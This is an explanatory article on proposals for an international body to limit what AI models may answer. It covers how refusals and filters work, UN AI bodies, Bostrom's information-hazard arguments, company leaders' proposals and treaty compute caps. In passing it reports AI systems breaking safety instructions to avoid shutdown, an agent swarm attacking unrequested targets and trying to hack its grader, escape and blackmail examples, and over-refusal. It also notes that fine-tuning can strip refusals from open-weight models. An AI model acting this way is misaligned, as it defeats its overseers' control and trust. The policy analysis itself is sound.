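# Proposals for an international body to restrict what AI models may answer, and the objections to them

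## What an international AI regulator would restrict

Supporters of an international AI regulator want states to create a body with the power to bind AI developers or governments. No such body exists. Supporters fear that AI could cause a global catastrophe, and some speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They worry mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. In public debate, people often call the idea "a UN for AI", and in one popular version the body would stop models from answering the most dangerous questions.

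To update a vaccine in time, a researcher might ask a chatbot what kinds of changes in a respiratory virus would let it escape the immunity that existing vaccines give. Someone planning an attack might ask the same question, in exactly the same words, to make the vaccine useless. Knowledge that serves both legitimate and harmful ends is called dual-use.

At present, the company that made a model mostly decides whether it answers. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed to assess AI research. The panel concludes that many decisions about safeguards (measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help), access and release therefore "sit inside private firms". Leading developers have begun to hold back models that pass a certain level of risk, but they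 set that level themselves, and no outside body checks it in a standard way. Governments have some power over the companies based in their countries. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, quotes the digital-rights lawyer Nighat Dad, who says that a handful of companies and the few governments that host them hold "the brakes".

### How a model comes to refuse

A refusal can come from the model itself or from a filter that blocks the answer. Developers usually combine several methods.

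A language model learns to refuse requests during training. It first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, which may well include a good deal of published biology, and at that stage it has no particular tendency to withhold anything. The developer then trains it further on example conversations and rewards responses that fit company policy, including refusals of requests the policy forbids. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread across millions or billions of numerical parameters, so the model contains no list of banned questions that an inspector could read or a regulator could amend. Because the model generalises from examples, it will sometimes answer requests its developer meant it to refuse, and sometimes refuse harmless or legitimate ones, which researchers call over-refusal. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that models give unsafe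 answers more readily in languages with little training text than in English.

Filters are programs separate from the main model, often smaller models trained to recognise a forbidden subject. One filter may check the user's request before the main model receives it, and another may check the answer as it appears. Each filter scores the text, and if the score is above a threshold, the system stops the answer or replaces it with a standard notice. A developer can change the threshold without retraining the main model, so filters are quicker to adjust than the model itself. A stricter threshold blocks more of the dangerous requests, but also more of the harmless ones that resemble them.

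Account checks are a way to assess the user. A company can ask who a customer is and where they work, watch for suspicious patterns over many conversations, and close accounts. It can also offer trusted access, giving vetted users help that it refuses to the public. This matters for the virus question because a filter cannot tell the researcher from the attacker if they send identical words, but an account check might.

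An answer restriction is a rule that a model must not give certain kinds of help. It differs from a rule about what a model is able to do, because a model that refuses to answer still has the ability to. A developer could also try to leave hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, but that would reduce the model's ability to help everyone, including vaccine researchers.

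Filters and account checks also depend on the company keeping the model on its own servers. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters ("weights") and run it without those safeguards, or modify it with further training that can weaken or remove its refusals. In its comparison of ways to release a model, the panel describes the developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open weights and "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary models.

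### Five points at which a rule can apply

A regulator could intervene at five points between the building of a model and the words on a user's screen. Intervening at each point would affect the virus question differently.

1. Training a model. A rule could forbid, cap or license the training of models above a certain size or level of ability. If the company never builds the model, nobody can put the question to it, and nobody can use it for anything else.

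2. Releasing its weights. A rule could let a company build a powerful model and run it on its own servers, but forbid it to publish the parameters. This is the point with no second chance, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The panel sets real benefits against this danger: developers in poorer countries have adapted open-weight models for forecasting crop yields and for medical imaging at the bedside.

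3. Putting it on the market. A regulator could demand tests, reports or formal approval before a company offers a model to customers, much as governments do with medicines and aircraft. The panel makes the same comparison, and observes that without independent testing of that sort, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The European Union already attaches duties to market entry. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems there will have to report serious incidents.

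4. Deciding who may use it. A rule could reserve some models, or some of their functions, for vetted people. Companies have done this on their own initiative. In April 2026 AI developers and large technology and financial institutions began using new models to find flaws in widely used software, and the developers kept those models from the general public. One model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being very secure. Defenders can repair such a flaw and attackers can exploit it, so the developers limited access to selected organisations.

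5. Limiting its answers. The model is on sale and the user has an account, but the rule forbids certain help, either to everyone or to everyone without special clearance. Only here does anybody have to decide whether the virus question itself is permissible.

Most published proposals for an international AI regulator would apply to the training, release or sale of models, and have much less to do with individual answers. "A UN for AI that stops models answering risky questions" is therefore a loose description of them. The objections that matter depend on whether the regulator restricts models or their answers. If nobody can define a dangerous question, that is a serious problem for a limit on answers but a small one for a cap on training. A cap on training, however, would take away the model's harmless uses along with the harmful ones.

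The five points also overlap. A regulator that approves models for sale could approve only those that refuse certain requests, which would restrict answers through a market rule. Some campaigners ask for red lines, which are uses or behaviours of AI that an agreement would forbid outright. A red line could apply at any of the five points, depending on its wording.

International texts contain little on the fifth point so far. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), from a July meeting in China, comes close. The chair urged leading AI companies to equip language models with "necessary guardrails" and called for preventing malicious use of AI. The statement has no legal force.

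### Misuse and loss of control

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, described the two fears behind the proposals in an interview with Kawamori, in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*. He said that as AI grows more capable, science can offer no assurance that a system won't cause a catastrophe "on its own" or that malicious users won't use it to cause one.

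Misuse is harm that a person, such as a malicious user, does with a model's help. In a loss of control, an AI system causes harm "on its own", acting against its operators' wishes, and they cannot stop it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 30 countries and international organisations support, groups the risks slightly differently, into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to ASIS International's summary. It counts only intentional harm as misuse and treats loss of control as a malfunction.

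Limits on what models may answer address misuse. They assume that a person asks for something harmful and that the model reliably does what its developer intended. Their effect depends on uplift, which is how much more likely the person is to complete the harmful task with the model than with the other sources they have. If a library would help the person just as much, refusing to answer protects few people.

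A loss of control can happen without anyone asking a dangerous question, and it involves a model that no longer obeys its instructions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that AI systems in laboratory tests have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. These test results do not show that a catastrophe is likely, but they suggest that refusals are a weak defence against loss of control, and that someone who worries mainly about this danger has reason to look to rules on training or release.

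### What the United Nations has now

A forum brings governments together and publishes reports, while a regulator can impose obligations and needs a way to verify that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. The UN is mostly a forum. It has "very limited direct enforcement power", according to the technology news site The Stack. It usually hosts treaty negotiations, and states then choose whether to ratify the treaties and write them into national law.

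The UN has two bodies dedicated to AI, both established by the General Assembly on 26 August 2025. The Assembly adopted their founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The resolution confines both bodies to non-military AI, which leaves a gap on biological weapons. The panel, one of the two bodies, accepts that malicious uses of biology and chemistry fall outside its mandate where they concern the military domain.

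The first body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They review existing research and write an annual summary report and shorter thematic briefs. The resolution requires the annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe a danger but has no mandate to prescribe a remedy. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the members in February 2026 over objections from the United States. The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

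People often compare the UN's AI panel with its climate panel, and the two are similar in some ways. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the differences in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments review the climate panel's drafts and approve its summaries, and a full cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year, and its designers tried to protect it from the influence of governments, companies and the UN's own agencies. Oweke doubts that it will stay protected from companies, since four of the forty experts work mainly for large American technology firms. The resolution is also vague about the panel's working procedures, because governments could not agree on more detail.

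The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting of up to two days. The Assembly set it up as "a platform to discuss international cooperation" and to share best practices. The agenda in the resolution includes safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, human oversight and the development of open AI models. The last item is hard to reconcile with any plan to restrict the release of weights. The agenda does not include limits on what models may answer.

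Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote an 18-page summary. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", including AI's promise for development and the persistent divides between countries in computing power, data and skills, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Such general agreement is perhaps to be expected. Joris de Mooij argues in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that including every country makes the process legitimate but also makes it hard to move beyond the minimum they can all accept.

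The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs, now from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, are to consult governments and agree "common understandings on priority areas". These will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation that led to both bodies. This formal task is more modest than The Stack's account of the Dialogue as a step towards international regulation.

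Two events in late November 2026 advanced the discussion but changed no one's powers. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to establish independent oversight, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. He cannot require them to do so, and he leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica (2026) notes. Soon afterwards, a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI and addresses support for the panel and the Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). It was to go before the full Assembly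 in December, Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports. Adoption would not create a regulator, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations to states.

The founding resolution allows the Assembly to reconsider the terms of both bodies during the 2027 review. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that this could give them "more teeth" to start working on norms and principles.

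## The case for a global regulator

People who want a global AI regulator rarely set out their whole argument in one place. Its parts come from two philosophy papers, from the heads of large AI companies, and from campaigners and UN officials. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Some knowledge, or some kinds of help, could let a few people kill very many.
2. AI models are coming to supply that help.
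3. One permissive developer or country can undo the caution of all the others.
4. Competition punishes those who are cautious alone.
5. So all developers and countries need a common, binding rule.

The first four steps are factual claims that evidence could support or undermine. The fifth also depends on a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, and people who agree on the facts may still disagree about that.

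### How a few people could kill very many

The first step in the argument draws most on the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The paper divides such hazards into several kinds. A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon is a data hazard because the danger lies in the specific details. An idea hazard can be dangerous without details. For example, a capable physicist who hears that fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent idea that anyone could already have looked up. Even a hint can help a would-be attacker, who must otherwise search for a good method among countless ways to do harm.

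Attention hazards are one reason to doubt the common defence that a chatbot only repeats what is in the library. A model that picks the relevant facts out of a large literature saves the attacker the search. But a regulator could create the same kind of hazard by publishing a list of forbidden questions, since the list would show everyone which subjects its drafters feared most. Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable.

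*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by Nick Bostrom, is about what would happen if some discovery made mass destruction easy. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and partly for that reason only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. Any science student could then have destroyed a city, and he thinks some people would have.

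Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would cause mass destruction even if it badly harmed them too. If each capable person has a small chance p of being willing, the chance that at least one of N capable people is willing is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose, for illustration, that p is one in a million. With a thousand capable people, the chance is about 0.1%. With a million it is about 63%, and with ten million it is close to certainty. On this view, the world has been safe mainly because very few people have been both willing and able. As evidence that willing people exist, Bostrom cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, and Al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

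The sum treats skill and willingness as independent, which they may not be. If long scientific training tends to put off or filter out people who want to kill at random, a tool that replaces the training would add more danger than expected from the head count.

A weapon that is hard to make can still threaten civilisation if it is destructive enough. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people need a year to make one small nuclear device, and thinks that most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead use that year to make a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, he expects that civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. This helps explain why advocates of AI rules so often discuss biology.

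Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

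### Whether AI models supply the help

In 2011 Bostrom worried about the spread of DNA synthesis machines because the genomes of several extremely dangerous pathogens were public. The newer claim is that AI models supply some of the skill that these machines do not provide.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that biological risks from AI "may soon follow" those to cybersecurity. His main evidence was that an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had shown that frontier models pose very real cybersecurity risks. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model could find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities in networks that people had believed highly secure. Amodei added in a footnote that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber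 risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the worst outcome could be far graver.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said at a summit in New Delhi in February that he expected "extremely capable biomodels" to become available as open-source software, according to an AFP report in QOSHE's *OpenAI's Altman* (2026). Goldstein goes further and suggests that a future AI able to improve itself could design biological weapons that no human has contemplated.

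All of these are forecasts. Progress in finding software flaws is some reason to expect progress in biology, but the skills may not fully transfer because software, unlike a pathogen, can be tested in seconds. Experiments on uplift, which compare people who have a model with people who do not, would settle the matter. Amodei's warning deserves some weight because Anthropic tests every model for dangerous capabilities in biology, as he told the UN Security Council. But he also sells the models, and a warning about a product's power can help advertise it.

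### Why caution by some may not be enough

The next part of Bostrom's story about easy nukes, in which Szilard tries to keep the secret, supports the third step. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. Suppose he nevertheless convinced the American government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. Students and professors who had lost their field would speculate about the reason, and some would guess right. Someone who opposed the ban might publish the answer on purpose. Even if nothing leaked in the United States, scientists in other countries would make the same discovery independently.

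If nine companies' chatbots refuse to say how a virus could escape existing vaccines and a tenth company's chatbot answers, an attacker will use the tenth. If the tenth company has released its model's weights, it can't later restrict the copies people have already downloaded.

However, the damage a lax developer does depends on how good its model is. A permissive model that knows little biology barely weakens the effect of other developers' caution, so the third step becomes stronger as the most permissive models catch up with the best ones.

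AI is also easier to regulate than easy nukes in one respect, because developers need enormous numbers of specialised chips to build a frontier model, not just a piece of glass and a battery. Goldstein notes that Nvidia, AMD and Intel lead the market for these chips and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture. A regulator enforcing a rule on training would therefore have relatively few firms to watch, at least for the most capable models. Once someone has published a model's weights, the regulator's position is much more like Szilard's.

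The fourth step explains why developers and countries might not be cautious even if they wanted to be. Bostrom gives another example from nuclear history. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere alight, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom supposes that the calculations had instead shown a 1% chance of ending all life, and that ruling it out would have taken ten more years. The leaders of the American bomb project would presumably have wanted the whole world to wait. But they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and they might have gone ahead with the test because waiting alone looked worse than the risk.

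Many people inside the AI companies describe their own position in similar terms. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In a June report that Goldstein discusses, Anthropic's staff argued that if several developers agreed to pause, each would have an enormous incentive to carry on in secret, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

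There is some evidence on the other side. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April without any treaty. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down voluntarily before and would do so again, and he denied that competition made this impossible. But ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had released new models within about a week of calling for a slower pace. Competition seems to limit how cautious a company can be, but not to rule out caution.

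Nearly all of this testimony is about how fast companies build models. It is less clear that a company loses business to competitors by refusing dangerous requests. Few paying customers want help with a biological weapon, so a company loses almost nothing by refusing such requests. It may lose more by refusing legitimate ones, for example when a vaccine researcher tires of a strict filter and moves to a competitor with a looser one. That gives companies a reason to loosen their filters, but probably a weaker one than their reason to build the next model first.

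### From a shared danger to a common rule

If the first four steps are right, some developers will not make voluntary promises, and those who do will be tempted to break them. A binding rule could address both problems if it covered everyone and someone could check compliance. Anthropic's staff similarly concluded that slowing AI development would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped.

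Bostrom himself draws a much more drastic conclusion, that civilisation would need real-time worldwide surveillance to be able to deal with any black ball of the easy-nukes type. An agency that licenses chatbots would be far more limited, and it would not stop someone who already had the knowledge.

He also describes more modest measures, such as background checks in some biological laboratories, that would partly protect against particular dangers. Governments could have a few closely monitored providers synthesise DNA as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. Current AI proposals are closer to this idea than to global surveillance. A model that stays on its developer's servers, behind account checks, is like the DNA service because a regulator can monitor the provider, while an open-weight model is more like the machine that anyone can buy.

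The fifth step is to judge whether even these measures are justified. Two people might agree that, without a regulator, there is a one in a thousand chance each decade that AI helps to cause a pandemic that kills 100 million people, or 100,000 expected deaths a decade. One might accept slower medical research and intrusive checks on scientists to reduce the danger. The other might think that the delays would kill more people than the rule would save, or that no government should hold such powers, and learning more about biology would not settle their disagreement.

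Amodei wants to slow down even though he has felt the harm delay can do. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

Bostrom did most to develop the first step of the argument, but he has not endorsed the last one, at least as a rule about information. In his 2011 paper, he wrote that the best response to an information hazard is in many cases to do nothing, because the benefits of information are so large. He also noted that policies to restrict information have often served special interests. He ended with two possible attitudes, one that would deliberately hold back some areas of knowledge and one that would keep an almost unlimited commitment to free inquiry, and said that it was not easy to tell which was better.

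The first four steps also do not show that the UN should make the rule. A group of countries that controlled the supply of advanced chips might achieve much of the same effect, and some of the best-known advocates prefer something like that.

### What the advocates ask for

Amodei's June essay is mainly a proposal for American law. He compares frontier models with cars, aircraft and medicines, and wants regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of American civil aviation. A qualified outside body would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three risks. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

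If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks, and he wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He would also require developers to protect their model weights from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

He had previously asked for little more than transparency, because he thought that rules written too early would miss the real dangers. In a rigid list of safety requirements, he writes, the ones that matter very little can easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. Anthropic ran into this problem with its own voluntary policy, which it could revise. The worry is stronger for a treaty that listed forbidden questions, since treaties are much harder to revise.

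Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that coordinates these rules, shares advanced chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so national regulators would have compatible standards but no international regulator above them. He hopes the whole world might eventually join. He also acknowledges that AI may come, perhaps soon, to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments may then need more aggressive measures.

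Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the essay's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Bostrom's remark about special interests gives that suspicion some support. However, the threshold for testing depends on computing power, so it would probably exempt most small developers, and the rule would let the government block Anthropic's own models.

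In February Altman suggested a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). By July he was proposing a forum led by the United States, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Its power would come largely from what it could offer, so it would have little influence over a country with good models of its own.

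Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. France had convened the meeting, which was the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements. He asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, misuse and loss of control, as AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports. Altman called for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share those reports, according to ABC News. None of these requests would by itself create a regulator, and at the same meeting the United States opposed any new global governance structure.

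Of these requests, the proposed ban on AI-built biological weapons comes closest to restricting what models may answer, but governments could write it in different ways. They could forbid people to use AI to build such weapons, which would add little to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention because that treaty already bans the weapons however they are made. They could require developers to make their models refuse to help. Or they could forbid the release of any model able to give serious help, even if it refuses. Amodei's request for a way to verify what models can do suggests that he wants more than a ban on using AI to build these weapons.

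The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, wants faster and more extensive action. Responding for the institute the next day in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to require companies to get a licence both before they develop a system and before they release it, and to guarantee that it is safe and controllable. He also wants executives to face criminal liability if their systems cause significant harm, and companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements to lose access to the market. He called on governments to halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

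That last demand could extend a national rule well beyond the country that makes it, because a foreign developer would have to comply or give up its customers in that country. The demand would not restrict a model whose weights are already free to download.

On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for international red lines on AI in a speech to the Human Rights Council, which cannot bind states. He asked countries that host or supply AI developers to act, and he also wanted independent verification and firm guarantees of safety, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). He said an AI that escapes its testing environment, or one that blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful". A year earlier, the campaign behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines had asked governments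 to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026.

### Why advocates disagree about what to restrict

Türk and Aguirre are mainly worried about loss of control, which answer restrictions do little to prevent. None of Türk's examples involves a user asking a dangerous question, and most of Aguirre's demands are about whether companies can control what they build.

In 2011, Bostrom treated advanced AI as a separate hazard, in which the threat comes from the program's own cognitive abilities. He wrote that a superintelligent program that could only exchange text with human gatekeepers might still escape by hacking or by persuading them to let it out. A rule about which subjects the program may discuss would not prevent this, since a conversation that looks harmless might be enough.

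In the summer of 2026, during a test at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading their performance. A restriction on what models may answer would not have prevented this, because the harm came from the agents' actions, not from answers. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the entire internet. His concern is about the trend, and he gives no calculation for it.

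His emphasis changed between June and September because of the incident and because AI had begun to speed up AI development. His September plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting the training of models, so his position differs noticeably from Aguirre's.

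The Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023. Amodei still thinks that this made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous ones would behave. But he believes that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

A limit on development would, at least in principle, reduce the risks of both misuse and loss of control, but it would leave existing models as they are, and the world would lose the harmless uses of any model that wasn't built. Someone who worries only about misuse doesn't need such a limit if safeguards reliably stop a model from helping the wrong people, and can welcome a model that knows more biology than any human. Someone who worries about loss of control may consider that same model already too dangerous to build.

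The two groups agree more readily about open weights. Misuse advocates object to releasing the weights of very capable models because users can strip out the safeguards, and loss-of-control advocates have reason to object because nobody can shut down copies running on thousands of private machines. Both groups can also support Amodei's narrow ban on AI-built biological weapons, although for loss-of-control advocates its main value would be as practice. Governments that learned to verify what models can do in biology might later use the same methods to enforce limits on development.

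## Proposed designs, and how a treaty rule would reach a chatbot

Several published designs go into more detail than Amodei and Altman did at the Security Council. No government has adopted any of them. Some are full treaty texts and others are only a few pages of principles, and they differ in what they would forbid.

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two civil-society groups, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. Signatories call on governments to reach a political agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that they can enforce. The organisers themselves aim only for a General Assembly resolution by that date inviting negotiations on a treaty, or a statement by ministers launching them. The organisers give examples of red lines, such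 as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but endorse none, because they think scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions.

The organisers also suggest a technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to verify that AI systems comply. The IAEA tracks nuclear material, inspects the places that hold it, and can refer violations to the UN Security Council. An "IAEA for AI" is still more an analogy than a draft, because its supporters would have to choose something to track in place of uranium, and drafters who have tried mostly chose advanced chips.

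*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries would open their markets to one another's firms. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) had outlined a similar body a month earlier. Both papers modeled their proposals on the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping, which check how well countries regulate airlines and ships.

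Two designs would cap the computing power that developers may use for training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents a short treaty that Akash Wasil helped to draft. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, proposes the other in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under its draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI capable of destroying humanity.

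Simon Chesterman, of the National University of Singapore, and Wendy Hall, of the University of Southampton, propose a much milder International AI Agency in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026). It would maintain a shared base of evidence, support common standards for testing and for reporting incidents, and help governments that lack experts, but it would not license every model.

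The newest proposal is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November 2026. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Who decides | How it finds breaches | Penalty |
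|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call | Uses and behaviours of AI that states agree to forbid | States by treaty, then national regulators | National audits and an international verification body | Severe penalties under national law |
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | Depends on its treaty; probably large-scale computing | Member states, through a board | Inspections and tracking of key materials | Referral to the Security Council |
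| Trager and colleagues | Unlicensed frontier models, developers and data centres | The organisation certifies countries; national regulators license firms | Reviews of each country; national monitoring of firms | Loss of market access and possibly of chip supplies |
| Miotti | Models above 10^24 training operations; duties above 10^21 | States at yearly conferences, later an agency | States report their own hardware; outside investigations still to negotiate | None stated; states report suspects to the Security Council |
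| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Training above 10^24 operations, some AI research, unmonitored chip clusters | A council of the United States and China, each with a veto | Chip tracking, inspectors, intelligence services, whistleblowers | Sanctions; in the last resort, cyber or military action |
| Chesterman and Hall | Nothing directly | A coalition of states, with scientists, companies and civil society | Shared monitoring and incident reports | None |
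| OpenAI | How capable AI may become relative to people | AI companies, by agreement | Not stated | Not stated |

### Certification and trade

To be certified, a country would first have to pass laws that meet the organisation's standards. Trager and colleagues sketch three kinds of licence: one for models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, one for the firms that train large models, and one for data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. The organisation would then review the country's rules and how well its regulator applies them. Certified countries would refuse goods made with AI in uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. For example, a carmaker in an uncertified country could lose its customers in certified countries if it used an AI model to design its cars.

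Trade sanctions often fail because each government would rather leave the cost of punishing to others. Trager and colleagues would therefore consider making the trade bans a condition of certification. Every member would then have the bans in its law from the start, and governments would have to act together to spare an offender. They concede that if one key state left, the stronger version of the agreement might collapse into a weaker one or fail. This is a serious weakness, since the United States and China have two of the largest markets and most of the leading developers.

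National regulators would deal with the companies directly, whereas the IAEA sends its own inspectors to nuclear sites. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement to protect secrets, because an international inspector who learned how a frontier model works could take the method to a rival country. But governments would have to trust foreign regulators, which may want their own countries' companies to win. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared international inspection to lift inspection, where a notice saying the owner had inspected the lift might not be very credible. Trager and colleagues quote him in support of an optional service in which the organisation would monitor companies for any government that asked, though a government with something to hide would presumably be the least likely to ask.

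### Caps on training

Miotti's treaty would require states to ban the development, possession and use of any model trained with more than 10^24 operations. Developers of models between 10^21 and 10^24 would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. A country that joined would therefore have to outlaw many existing models, including open-weight ones already on people's computers.

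The MIRI draft would leave existing models in use and restrict new training. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, or retrain an existing one with more than 10^23. A new run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the training code used only techniques on an approved list. An international technical body could pause the run if it saw worrying abilities in the model.

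To prevent people from secretly assembling enough chips for training, the draft would also require owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, they would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24.

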